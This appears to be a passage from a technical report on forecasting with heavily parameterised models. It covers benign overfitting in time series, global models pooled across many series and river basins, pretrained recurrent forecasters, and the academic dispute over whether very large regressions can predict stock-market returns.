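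The effective sample size also depends on what the forecaster wants to estimate. With 120 observations and a true coefficient of 0.9 linking each month to the next, the standard error of the estimated coefficient is about $\sqrt{(1-0.9^2)/120} = 0.04$. If the true coefficient were 0, the standard error would be 0.09. Strong dependence therefore makes the coefficient easier to estimate, but the mean harder. Next month's forecast relies mostly on the coefficient, while a forecast two years ahead is close to the mean, so 120 observations can be plenty for a short horizon and far too few for a long one.

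Cutting the series into overlapping windows adds no information. With twelve inputs and one target per window, 120 months give 108 windows containing 1,404 numbers, but only 120 distinct measurements. Training on all the windows is still sensible, because dropping some would discard pairs of inputs and targets. The number of windows overstates the information most when the horizon is long. If the target is total sales over the next twelve months, the series contains 109 such totals, and neighbouring totals share eleven months. Even if the monthly figures are independent, the 109 totals estimate the average year no better than ten separate years would.

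### Exact fits to dependent data

Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting assume independent observations. *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Model with Over-Parameterization* (Nakakita and Imaizumi, 2022) drops this assumption. The outcome is again a weighted sum of many features plus noise, and the forecaster uses the minimum-norm solution, but the features and the noise are now normally distributed processes that can each be correlated over time.

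In the simplest case, all directions in feature space have the same pattern of correlation over time. An exact fit to 120 months solves 120 equations, one for each month. If we subtract 0.9 times each month's equation from the next month's, the new equations have the same solutions, so the minimum-norm solution does not change. But if the features follow the autoregression above, the new features are independent from month to month. The minimum-norm fit therefore behaves as if the original features were independent, and the forecaster does not need to know the coefficient. Nakakita and Imaizumi call this implicit decorrelation.

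The subtraction also changes the noise. If the noise has the same correlation over time as the features, it also becomes independent, and the error bound is the same as for independent data. If the noise was already independent, the subtraction makes it larger relative to the features. With a coefficient of 0.9, fitted noise then adds about 9.5 times as much error on average, and the bound allows for a factor of up to 19. This is because the model needs large weights to fit noise that jumps from month to month using features that hardly change. In the earlier example with 12,005 features and 120 observations, these correlated features would raise the error from fitted noise from about 0.05 to about 0.5 times the noise variance.

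If the directions have different correlation patterns, no single subtraction works for all of them, and the signal the fit misses also depends on the memory of the process. Nakakita and Imaizumi assume that the correlation between values $h$ steps apart is at most a constant times $h^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the process has short memory, and their bound on the missed signal shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as it does for independent data. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the process can have long memory, and the bound shrinks only like $n^{-\alpha/2}$. If the total variance of the features stays fixed, halving the bound takes four times as much data with short memory and sixteen times as much with $\alpha = 0.5$. The autoregression has short memory because $0.9^h$ eventually falls faster than any power of $h$.

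Overfitting can therefore be benign in time series, even with long memory, if the feature variances meet conditions like those for independent data. This is less reassuring for a short series, because a rate of convergence leaves out constant factors such as the factor of 9.5. The theorem also requires the noise to be independent of the features at all times. That rules out the most common forecasting model, which predicts a series from its own past, because this month's noise is part of next month's input. A regression of sales on outside indicators could satisfy the condition. Finally, the theorem concerns error on a new, independent draw of the features, which resembles a month long after the sample ends more than it resembles the next month.

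### One model for many series

A retailer with 120 months of sales for one product usually has records for thousands of other products. It can fit a separate local model to each series, or one global model to many series at once. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2021) compares the two approaches with a simple generalisation bound.

Take $K$ independent series, each worth $N$ independent observations, and a loss between 0 and 1. The local approach picks one of $|H|$ candidate models for each series, and the global approach picks one of $|J|$ candidates for the whole set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalisation gap, averaged over the series, is at most

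$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log|H| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} \ \text{ (local)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\log|J| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} \ \text{ (global)}.$$

Choosing one of three models for each of $K$ series means choosing among $3^K$ combinations, so the complexity of the local approach grows with the number of series. The amount of data grows too, so the factor $K$ nearly cancels and extra series hardly improve the local bound. The global model's complexity stays fixed as the data accumulate.

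Suppose each parameter is a 64-bit number, which can take about $2^{64}$ values and so adds 44.4 to the logarithm. The M1 competition, a forecasting contest from the 1980s, has 617 monthly series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman estimate that automatically fitting a separate ARIMA model, a standard linear time-series model, to each series takes about 1,600 parameters in total. Their global linear model has 25. If each series is worth 60 independent observations, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.98 for the local models and 0.12 for the global one.

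By the same count, the 64-unit LSTM with 16,961 parameters is as complex as about 5,654 separate smoothing models with three parameters each. For a retailer with 10,000 products, one such LSTM is therefore simpler than a separate smoothing model for each product. Like other capacity bounds, this one is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute value. Lowering the LSTM's bound to 0.2 would require about 9.4 million independent observations.

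The bound applies to the average error over all the series. For a single series, with the same candidate models, the local approach has the better guarantee, because a global model's fit to that series is balanced against its fit to the others. The bound also requires the series to be independent, but the same holidays and recessions affect sales of all a retailer's products. If the forecast errors of every pair of series have a correlation of 0.1, 617 series give about as much information about the average error as ten independent ones, and a million would give hardly any more.

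Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a single function can match the forecasts of any procedure that fits a separate model to each series, provided the function takes the whole series as input. It can map each distinct series to the forecast from that series' own model, and identical series would get the same forecast from the local procedure anyway. Using one function for every series therefore need not restrict the forecasts, however different the series are. However, the function in the proof is little more than a lookup table, so the result does not show that training would find it or that it would forecast well.

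The equivalence can fail if the global model uses only the most recent observations. Two products may have had identical sales for the past twelve months but different sales before that. A global model with a twelve-month window must give them the same forecast, even though local models could forecast them differently. Global models therefore need longer memory than local ones. A recurrent network can in principle distinguish the two products if it carries its state through the whole series, but not if it resets its state before each twelve-month window.

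### Benchmarks for global models

Experiments support the case for longer memory. On the M1 monthly series, the global linear model with 25 lags was more accurate than every local method in the comparison. The global model's error fell by almost 30% when it used 13 lags instead of 12. With 13 lags, a model can add last year's change between the same two months to the latest value, which it cannot do with 12. However, Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared all the possible memory lengths on the test data, so a forecaster who had to choose the length in advance might do somewhat worse.

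A global model can also be too simple. On the 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition, the global linear model never matched the accuracy of the local methods, while a global feedforward network with five layers of 32 units came close. Makridakis and colleagues got much worse results on M3 data by training a separate LSTM for each series, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to pooling alone.

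The hardest test pooled all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, from hourly to yearly, and used only 12 lags as input. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of one-step forecasts. MASE divides a method's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the series' own past.

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| ARIMA, one model per series | 0.762 |
| Exponential smoothing, one model per series | 0.764 |
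| Global linear model | 0.928 |
| Global network | 0.815 |
| One network for each data frequency | 0.763 |
| Global network, given the frequency and other features of each series | 0.760 |

Pooling very different series clearly made the plain global models' forecasts worse. The network's accuracy recovered to about that of the best local method once it was given information about the kind of series it was forecasting.

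Similarity between the series does not fully explain why global models forecast well. Montero-Manso and Hyndman split the M4 monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate linear model to each group. The forecasts improved, even though the series in a random group are no more alike than those in the full set. The extra parameters must have helped, which suggests that one linear model was too simple for that many series. In a comparison across the M1, M3, M4 and tourism data, local methods tended to have lower in-sample error and larger generalisation gaps than global ones, which is consistent with the bound.

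A recurrent network that combined both approaches had already won the M4 competition in 2018. Its designer, Slawek Smyl, gave each series its own exponential-smoothing parameters for level and seasonality, and trained an LSTM shared across many series to forecast what remained.

### One river or 531

River flow offers a more direct test of how much other series contribute to a recurrent network. Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019), in *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, trained LSTMs on different numbers of US river basins and years of daily data. The networks received recent weather and 27 fixed attributes of each basin, such as its elevation and soil type, and predicted the day's flow. The score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting a basin's mean flow scores 0. These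 are the median scores on a separate decade of data from the same basins:

| Years of training data | 13 basins | 26 basins | 53 basins | 265 basins | 531 basins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Increasing the number of basins from 13 to 531 raises the score by 0.25 with three years of data and by 0.11 with nine, so pooling helps most when the records are short. The gains shrink as the number of basins grows, and with nine years of data the last doubling adds only 0.01.

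Data from other rivers is also less useful than data from the same river. Training on 13 basins over six years gives a score of 0.57, compared with 0.48 for 26 basins over three years, although both provide the same number of daily flows. Gauch and colleagues see the same tendency in their results, though they have few comparisons of this kind.

*Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) compared LSTMs trained separately on each of 531 basins with one LSTM trained on all of them. The training data ran from October 1999 to September 2008, and the test data covered the decade before. Both kinds of model used ten training runs from different random starts. The single-basin networks had an advantage because their width, dropout, learning rate and batch size were tuned for each basin, while the pooled network used settings from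 an earlier study. The pooled network still had clearly better scores across the basins. Two traditional hydrological models, by contrast, did better when calibrated to one basin at a time.

Kratzert and colleagues also divided the basins at random into groups of about 11, 27, 53, 106, 177 and 266 and trained a network on each group. The median test score rose with group size and was still rising when all 531 basins were used. Networks trained on similar basins, grouped by region or by physical attributes, did better than those trained on random groups of the same size, but worse on average than the network trained on all the basins. In these data, using more basins helped more than using similar ones.

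This finding had not changed common practice by 2023. Kratzert and colleagues surveyed 150 papers on LSTMs for river flow from 2021 to 2023, and 122 of them used models trained on individual basins.

### Parameters per observation in the river study

The larger number of observations per parameter does not explain the result. The pooled network has 256 hidden units and, with the weather series and basin attributes as inputs, roughly 300,000 parameters. Nine years of daily flows in 531 basins give about 1.75 million observations, so the network has about 0.17 parameters per observation.

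Each single-basin network had 8, 16 or 32 hidden units and was trained on 3,288 daily observations. If it had five to fifteen weather inputs, the 32-unit version had 1.5 to 1.9 parameters per observation and the 8-unit version had 0.14 to 0.24. With 8 units, a single-basin network can therefore match the pooled network's ratio. The tuning included that option for every basin, but the single-basin networks still did worse overall.

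The pooled data cover rivers in many different conditions, which the ratio does not reflect. Nine years of data from one dry basin may include no major flood, and changing the network's size cannot make up for that. The 1.75 million observations are also far from independent, since flow changes slowly from day to day and neighbouring basins share their weather.

In some basins, a network trained on a smaller group of basins was significantly better than the pooled network. Kratzert and colleagues could not reliably predict which model would perform better in a given basin from scores in the training or validation period. A separate model built to predict this from basin attributes and flow patterns also failed. A likely reason is that squared error depends heavily on a few large floods. The nine-year validation period contains about 3,300 daily flows per basin but perhaps only a handful of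 such floods, so its effective sample size for comparing two models is small.

### The output ceiling

A limit in the last layer accounts for part of the single-basin networks' trouble with floods. The LSTM's prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$, which all lie between $-1$ and $1$. Whatever the weather, the prediction cannot exceed

$$b + \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $b$ is the constant and the $w_i$ are the output weights. With 16 units and weights of 0.5, for example, it can never exceed $b + 8$. Training enlarges these weights only as far as the flows in the training data require.

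In the test decade, 10 observed flows across all the basins exceeded the pooled network's ceiling, while 6,346 exceeded the ceiling of the single-basin network for their basin. Those 6,346 flows were about 0.3% of the roughly 1.9 million daily flows, or about twelve days per basin, but they fell on the days of highest flow, when a flood forecast matters most. A single-basin network was certain to underestimate them, even if its average training error was low.

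A higher ceiling makes it possible for the network to predict a large flood but does not ensure that it will. Kratzert and colleagues note that no model captured all the extreme events, even in the training data. The pooled network also differs in more than its varied training data, because it has at least eight times as many hidden units, which add terms to the sum. Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM*, point out that the ceiling rises with network size when the weights are random but that the relation is more complicated after training. It is therefore unclear how much of the higher ceiling comes from the varied data and how much from network size. A sales forecaster can run into the same limit when a product's sales grow well beyond their past range.

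### Recurrent networks trained on millions of series

Pretrained forecasters take pooling much further. A developer trains one network on a huge collection of series, and users apply it to new series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Most of these models are Transformers, but some of the strongest are recurrent. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) describes TiRex, a recurrent forecaster from 2025 with 35 million parameters. It uses a variant of the LSTM in which an exponential function replaces the usual squashing function in the gates. TiRex reads the series in short blocks called patches and treats the future as a run of missing patches, so it does not feed its own forecasts back in as inputs. This limits the build-up of errors over long horizons.

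*TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several related series at once and to outside inputs such as calendar data. The extended model uses 38.4 million parameters for a single series and 82.5 million for several. Its training pool contains about 30 million series from a public collection that covers many fields, 15 million artificial series drawn from random statistical processes, and 2.5 million from a collection published with the GIFT-Eval benchmark. The pool contains more series than the single-series model has parameters. For a user with 120 months of sales to forecast from, the single-series model has 320,000 parameters per observation, but this ratio has no bearing on overfitting because the user does not fit any parameters to those months.

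GIFT-Eval consists of 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets. Podest and colleagues removed from the training pool the datasets that overlap with GIFT-Eval, and TiRex-2 then scored a MASE of 0.697. A comparable version of Chronos-2, a leading Transformer with 120 million parameters, scored 0.720.

On fev-bench, a benchmark with 100 tasks, Chronos-2 was slightly more accurate than TiRex-2. Its error, measured by MASE, was 35.5% lower than that of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. The reduction was 33.7% for TiRex-2 and 30.0% for the original TiRex.

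Model size explains little of this success. *Reverso* (2026) describes a family of much smaller pretrained forecasters, one of which has 2.6 million parameters and an error of 0.706 on GIFT-Eval. TiRex-2 has about 15 times as many parameters, but its error is only 1.3% lower.

Real training data may not be essential. *TempoPFN* (2025) presents a linear recurrent network trained only on artificial series. On monthly patient counts from hospitals, its error score for probabilistic forecasts was 0.840, against 0.830 for TiRex. One dataset is weak evidence, but the result suggests that much of what these networks learn is a general skill, such as recognising a trend or seasonal pattern in a series' past values.

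Two results indicate that training on data from the target source still improves forecasts. When Podest and colleagues added the training portions of the GIFT-Eval datasets to the pool, the MASE of TiRex-2 fell from 0.697 to 0.678. Laglil and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained model on the user's own data, consistently improved on zero-shot forecasts. The length of the history the network reads can also affect accuracy. Limiting TiRex-2 to about 2,000 time steps instead of 8,000 raised its GIFT-Eval error by about 2% but made almost no difference on fev-bench.

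Zero-shot success is strong evidence that a recurrent network with millions of parameters can forecast a short series well without being trained on it. It is weaker evidence that the network can forecast unfamiliar kinds of series. GIFT-Eval includes electricity and weather data, and the training pool still contained other electricity and weather data after the developers removed the overlapping datasets. The benchmark therefore mostly tests new series of familiar kinds. Its result also depends on how thoroughly the developers kept test series out of the training pool.

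The error identity from the start of this report helps to separate these cases. For a pretrained network, the old process includes selecting a series from the pool, so a new series that could have come from the pool tests the generalisation gap. If a series behaves unlike anything in the pool, the extra error belongs to the second bracket, the change in process. The average error over familiar series does not limit this extra error.

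A forecaster who is unsure which case applies has to test the network on the series itself, but a short series holds little information. Two years of monthly data contain only two non-overlapping twelve-month periods for checking a forecast of annual sales, however many series the network was trained on.

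## Large models and weak signals: the dispute over stock returns

The most contested test of forecasting with more parameters than observations concerns the monthly return of the US stock market. Its models are linear regressions on thousands of random nonlinear features and, unlike recurrent networks, carry no state from one month to the next. The test is still relevant to recurrent networks, because such a regression behaves like a very wide network that trains only its output layer, and because the test uses a real time series with rolling forecast origins. It also covers the case of a weak signal, since stock returns are so noisy that a model may have almost nothing to learn, whereas sales and river flow contain strong patterns.

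### The virtue of complexity

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that simple models "severely understate return predictability" compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They start from 15 predictors: last month's market return and 14 standard ones, such as inflation, interest rates and the ratio of dividends to share prices. They then mix these 15 numbers, $x$, with random weights $w$ and pass the result through two waves, which gives a pair of random Fourier features:

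$$\sin(2\,w^\top x) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(2\,w^\top x).$$

Drawing $w$ 6,000 times gives 12,000 features. The random weights stay fixed, and a ridge regression fits one coefficient per feature to the latest 12 months of returns. The largest model therefore has 1,000 parameters per observation.

The forecast determines how much to invest in the market for the next month. Kelly and colleagues judge the resulting strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return in excess of a safe deposit's, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. They consider squared error a poor guide to an investor's gains. If every forecast were ten times too large, the squared error would be very high, but the strategy's average excess return and its standard deviation would both grow tenfold, so the Sharpe ratio would not change.

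Their theory predicts that the Sharpe ratio dips near the interpolation threshold and then rises as the model gains features, even if some relevant predictors are missing. Their results for 1930 to 2020 follow this pattern. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2022), the working-paper version of the study, gives these annual figures for models with a strong ridge penalty:

| | Holding the market | 15 predictors | 12,000 features |
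|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Information ratio | – | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| t-statistic of the information ratio | – | 3.06 | 2.89 |
| Worst month, in standard deviations | −4.48 | −2.43 | −1.23 |

The information ratio is the Sharpe ratio of the part of the return that market exposure does not explain. A t-statistic above about 2 is conventionally considered significant. The large model earned slightly less per unit of risk than the market did, so its value comes from combining it with the market. With hindsight, the best mix would have had a Sharpe ratio of $\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.31^2}$, or about 0.59. The strategy cut its investment to almost nothing before 14 of the 15 recessions in the period. Its information ratio was about half as large after 1975 as before.

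The plain regression on 15 predictors did almost as well here, but only with a penalty. Without one, its Sharpe ratio was −0.11. With 15 parameters and 12 observations, it is close to the interpolation threshold, so part of the gain from complexity comes from moving away from the size at which models perform worst. The large model still had an information ratio of 0.26 relative to the penalised small one, with a t-statistic of 2.5. Kelly and colleagues add that their results do not justify including arbitrary predictors.

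### Did the regression learn anything?

Brown (2025) reports in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* that at least six papers had challenged the finding by August 2025. In the most detailed challenge, *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) asks how anyone could learn to time the market from 12 months of data.

When a linear regression has more parameters than observations, its minimum-norm forecast is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Here it is

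$$\hat r = k^\top K^{-1} r,$$

where $r$ lists the 12 training returns, $K$ holds the similarity between each pair of training months, and $k$ holds the similarity between the current month and each of them. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity of two months is close to $\exp(-2d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between their 15 predictors. At a distance of 0.5 it is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14.

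Most of the predictors change slowly, so the months most like the current one are usually the latest ones, and their returns get the largest weights. The forecast is therefore a form of momentum, or trend-following, and is high when the market has recently risen. When the predictors become volatile, all the distances grow and the weights shrink. If the distances double from 0.5 to 1, for example, the similarities fall by more than three quarters. The strategy therefore invests less in turbulent times, which may be why it cut its investment before recessions.

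Nagel built a substitute rule by hand that behaves the same way. It weights the past 12 returns in the proportions 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, then divides by the recent variance of the predictors. The rule uses no regression, yet its information ratio was 0.39, against 0.26 for the version of the large model that Nagel tested. After Nagel controlled for this rule's returns, the large model's unexplained return fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic fell from 2.42 to 0.95.

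The regression might still have learned from the data that momentum is profitable. To check, Nagel added an artificial component to the market's returns that made them tend to reverse. A method that learned from the data would have stopped following the trend. The regression kept following it and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19. The t-statistic of the loss is only −1.8, and the added component is much noisier than real returns, so the size of the loss means little. The weights on recent returns stayed positive, which is better evidence that the regression had not learned from the data.

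In a second experiment, Nagel kept the returns unchanged and scrambled the predictors by randomly flipping the sign of each monthly shock. This destroys most of the predictors' information about the direction of the market but keeps their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods. The information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.255 to 0.228.

Nagel also calculated how much a regression could learn under ideal conditions, with 12,000 uncorrelated predictors that each matter a little and a signal as strong as in the theoretical examples of Kelly and colleagues. With 12 observations, the expected annual Sharpe ratio is 0.017. Even if returns contained no noise, it would be only about 0.10, because a regression can learn about only 12 of the 12,000 directions from 12 observations. The large model's actual Sharpe and information ratios were several times higher, so they must have come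 from something other than this kind of learning.

Nagel does not reject large models in general. With decades of data, the same method could average the returns that followed similar conditions in the distant past, which is a reasonable way to forecast. However, the method also produced volatility-timed momentum with windows of 60 and 120 months.

### Intercepts, averaging and noisy inputs

Daniel Buncic objects to two choices in the original procedure. Kelly and colleagues fitted their regressions without an intercept, the constant that lets a model forecast the average return when the predictors are uninformative. They also calculated the performance of 1,000 strategies, each with its own random weights, and averaged the results. Buncic instead averaged the forecasts and then measured the performance of the combined forecast. When he included an intercept and averaged in this order, performance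 no longer rose with complexity.

The order of averaging matters most for small models. The forecast from a regression on two random features depends heavily on which two were drawn, so the average Sharpe ratio of 1,000 such forecasts is low. Averaging the forecasts first cancels much of that randomness, which makes the small models look better and flattens the curve.

Another problem is that investors measure many predictors with error. Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi found that such errors can limit the gains from complexity, according to CXO Advisory's *Factor Model Complexity Versus Predictive Power* (2025). Random Fourier features are quite sensitive to these errors. Suppose each of the 15 predictors contains an independent error of a tenth of its standard deviation. The quantity inside the sine then typically shifts by $2 \times \sqrt{15} \times 0.1$, or about 0.77, an eighth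 of a full wave. Adding more features cannot remove this error, because they all use the same 15 mismeasured numbers.

### The reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answer that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They have a good point about averaging. Combining 1,000 models with two features each gives a forecast that uses 2,000 features, so Buncic's "simple" model is a complex one. They call the benefit of such combinations the virtue of ensemble complexity. If they are right, the flatter curve does not show that simple models are as good as complex ones.

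They also ran their own placebo test, simulating predictors with the same persistence as the real ones but with constant volatility. The strategy stopped working, so persistence alone cannot explain the profits. Nagel replies that constant volatility removes the feature that makes the strategy vary its investment. The two placebo tests are consistent with each other. The profits survive when the predictors lose most of their directional information, but disappear when the predictors' volatility stops changing.

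Kelly and Malamud accept that rules based on predictor volatility describe the model's behaviour well, and Nagel concedes that a nonlinear model could in principle use volatility as a genuine signal. They still disagree about whether the regression learned the rule from the data or would have applied it regardless. Kelly and Malamud object that the rule is not a fair benchmark because Nagel derived it from their model and nobody was using it before. This is a fair objection to calling the rule an obvious alternative for an investor in 1930, but it does not answer the experiment with reversing returns, where the regression applied the same rule to data in which the rule lost money.

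Kelly and Malamud give a stronger answer to the limits on learning. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters per observation, from effective complexity, and argue that performance depends on how the signal is arranged. Nagel assumes the signal is spread evenly over 12,000 uncorrelated directions. If it lies instead in the few directions where the features vary most, a regression can learn far more from the same data, as in Bartlett and colleagues' account of benign overfitting. But slow-moving predictors vary little within any 12 months, so the regression would have little variation to learn from even if the signal were arranged favourably.

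A related defence is that poor measured accuracy does not prove that returns are unpredictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) develops a way to estimate a lower bound on true predictability from the results of models that cannot fully learn it, and applies the method to regressions with up to 20,000 random features. Such a correction makes sense because, by the simple regression formula, a minimum-norm fit with ten uncorrelated features per observation captures on average only a tenth of the squared signal. A real signal can therefore look much weaker than it is.

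On the intercept, Kelly and Malamud point out that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. However, the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, and those average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

Exchange rates provide a separate test of the intercept. Kilic (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, applied the method to eight currencies against the dollar. With a 120-month window and no intercept, a strategy based on inputs to central banks' interest-rate decisions had a Sharpe ratio of almost 0.40. Adding an intercept made its returns statistically insignificant, so the strategy had mostly captured each currency's average drift. The forecasts beat a random walk, which predicts no change, for the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen, but averaged over all eight currencies they did not beat it at any penalty strength.

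### The historical average

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compare the large model with the historical average, which is the mean return over the same training window. The model would forecast this average if its features were useless. With a 12-month window, the average is a simple form of momentum, so their comparison is similar to Nagel's.

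They used the same 15 predictors and 12,000 features, added an intercept, and averaged the forecasts from 100 sets of random weights. Without a penalty, the test error showed clear double descent, jumping when the number of features came close to the number of months and then falling as the model grew. A penalty of $10^9$ gave a lower error at every model size. A penalty that large shrinks the features' coefficients almost to zero and leaves only the intercept, so the model with the lowest error was effectively forecasting the historical average.

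Here are their results for 1931 to 2020 with the 12-month window. The second column compares squared error with that of the historical average, and a negative figure means the forecast was worse than that average. The last column gives the t-statistic of the return that remains after accounting for the market and a strategy based on the historical average.

| | Improvement in squared error | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic |
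|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | – | 0.43 | – |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | −1% | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, penalty of 1,000 | 0% | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen by validation | −1% | 0.43 | 0.69 |

None of the large models beat the historical average by a statistically reliable margin, and holding the market had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of them, at 0.51. The 12-month average had timing ability before 1975, when its Sharpe ratio was 0.52 against the market's 0.46. After 1975, its ratio was 0.35 and the market's was 0.56. The large models' performance rose and fell with that of the 12-month average.

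The row with validation is closest to what an investor could have done, because Guo and colleagues chose each penalty using only the data available at the time. The procedure selected the largest candidate penalty in 48% of months. The median effective degrees of freedom were about 2.5, including the intercept, so a model with 12,000 features was usually about as flexible as one with two or three parameters.

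Guo and colleagues also replaced the features in each window with a block from a randomly chosen period but left the returns in place, so the features had no connection with the returns they were supposed to predict. Over 100 repetitions, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real features.

They also explain why the original models worked without an intercept. Over 12 months the predictors change so little that many of the random features are nearly constant, and a weighted sum of constants can act as an intercept. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average, the features could no longer do this, and the Sharpe ratio of the model with a penalty of 1,000 and no intercept fell from 0.46 to 0.12. With an explicit intercept it was 0.45, so Kelly and Malamud are right that including one does not destroy the main result. But the fall to 0.12 shows that the result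 depends largely on having an intercept, whether explicit or supplied by the nearly constant features.

With a 120-month window and a weak penalty, however, the large model added significantly to the historical average over the full period. The gain was not significant in either half of the period, or when the penalty was chosen by validation. Guo and colleagues therefore give this result little weight, but they do not conclude that returns are unpredictable. Their block test cannot distinguish features that contain no signal from features whose signal is too weak to learn in 12 months.

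### Falling error with nothing to learn

The second descent needs no signal at all. If the true coefficients are all zero, the large model has no signal to miss, and the formula for uncorrelated features leaves only the fitted noise. With noise variance $s^2$ and $c$ parameters per observation, the excess error past the threshold is $s^2/(c-1)$:

| Parameters per observation | Excess error, as a share of the noise variance |
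|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,000% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

All of these models fit their training data exactly, and the largest has a ten-thousandth of the excess error of the smallest. None has learned anything, because the data contained no signal. The larger models do better only because they spread the fitted noise more thinly. Their error falls towards that of a model with no features but never goes below it.

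The Sharpe ratio can rise for the same reason. The market has gone up on average, so a steady positive investment earns a return. As a model with an intercept grows, its forecasts become less erratic and settle near the average, so its strategy comes to resemble a steady investment. Kelly and colleagues guard against this by also reporting information ratios relative to the market. But a 12-month average changes over time, so a comparison with the market alone does not account for the momentum in that average.

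It is also uncertain how far the rise continues. Nagel notes that information ratios near 0.30 appear only with 100 to 1,000 parameters per observation, whereas *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) reports that the empirical gains end at about 50.

### Sparse and dense exact fits

All these unpenalised regressions use the minimum-norm solution. Another option is the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. Suppose a single observation has features 1 and 2 and an outcome of 2. The minimum-norm solution has coefficients 0.4 and 0.8, while the sparse one has 0 and 1. Both fit this observation exactly, but they give different forecasts for almost any new observation.

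Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, compare the two rules on a different problem, building a portfolio of many individual stocks using each company's characteristics. They generated up to 432 million candidate factors, each a portfolio with weights based on random features, and used training windows of 180 months. The sparse solution needs at most 180 of these factors, one for each month in the window.

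With fewer candidates, the dense solution had the higher Sharpe ratio. As candidates were added, its ratio levelled off while the sparse solution's kept rising, and at 432 million candidates the sparse solution led by 3.59 to 3.53. A single crossing with such a small lead is weak evidence that sparse solutions are better. But the comparison does show that two models with the same candidates, the same data and zero in-sample error can respond differently to added size. This is consistent with the experiments on linear recurrent networks, in which the starting weights and the learning rate determined which exact fit training reached.

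The models behind these portfolios also had much more data to learn from than the market-timing models. Each month supplies returns for many stocks, and combining them averages out some of the noise. Nagel expects large models to be more useful in this setting, particularly with long training windows.

### Harmless overfitting is not skill

Overfitting is harmless when the noise a model has memorised adds little to its error on new data. A model has forecasting skill when it beats a forecast that ignores its predictors. The unpenalised regression on stock returns overfits harmlessly but has no skill. It reproduces 12 noisy returns exactly, yet its squared error on new data is only about 1% above that of the historical average. In the earlier example with 12,005 features, where five strong directions carried all the signal, the model that fitted the data exactly overfitted harmlessly and also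 had skill. Its excess error was 0.08, against 4 for always predicting zero.

A forecaster cannot tell these cases apart from a plot of test error against model size, because the error falls in both. The plot must also show the error of a simple benchmark, calculated from the same training window and chosen before the forecaster sees the results. The historical average works for stock returns, and the value from the same month last year might work for monthly sales. An LSTM whose test error keeps falling as it grows has shown no skill until that error drops below the benchmark's.

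## What happens when the process changes

A network that beats its benchmark in a test on past data can still forecast worse than the benchmark later, because the test covers only the process that produced those data. The second bracket in the error identity is the change in expected error when that process changes, calculated as the expected error under the future process minus the expected error under the old one. Its size depends on what changed and how heavily the model relied on it.

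### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

Suppose a utility predicts electricity demand from temperature. A run of hotter summers brings temperatures that were rare in the training data, but households respond to each temperature as they did before. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs while their relation to the outcome stays the same. If many households then install air conditioning, demand on a 30-degree day will be higher than it used to be, and this change in the relation between temperature and demand is called posterior drift.

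A structural break is an abrupt, lasting change in the process, whether in the inputs, the relation or both. The competitor that opens next door to the shop in month 121 causes a break. Air conditioning spreads over years, so it causes drift instead.

The same event can count as either covariate shift or posterior drift, depending on the model's inputs. If the utility's model included the number of air conditioners, their spread would be a covariate shift. If the model leaves that number out, their spread changes the relation between temperature and demand, which is posterior drift.

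Australian rivers provide a real case of posterior drift. In *The influence of multiyear drought on the annual rainfall-runoff relationship*, Saft, Western and colleagues (2015) describe how streamflow fell further during the Millennium drought, which began in the late 1990s, than in earlier years with comparable rainfall. The relation between annual rainfall and runoff shifted significantly in about 46% of the long dry periods they tested in the south-east of the country. A network that had learned the old relation would have predicted too much water in those cases, even with perfect rainfall data.

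### Covariate shift and memorised noise

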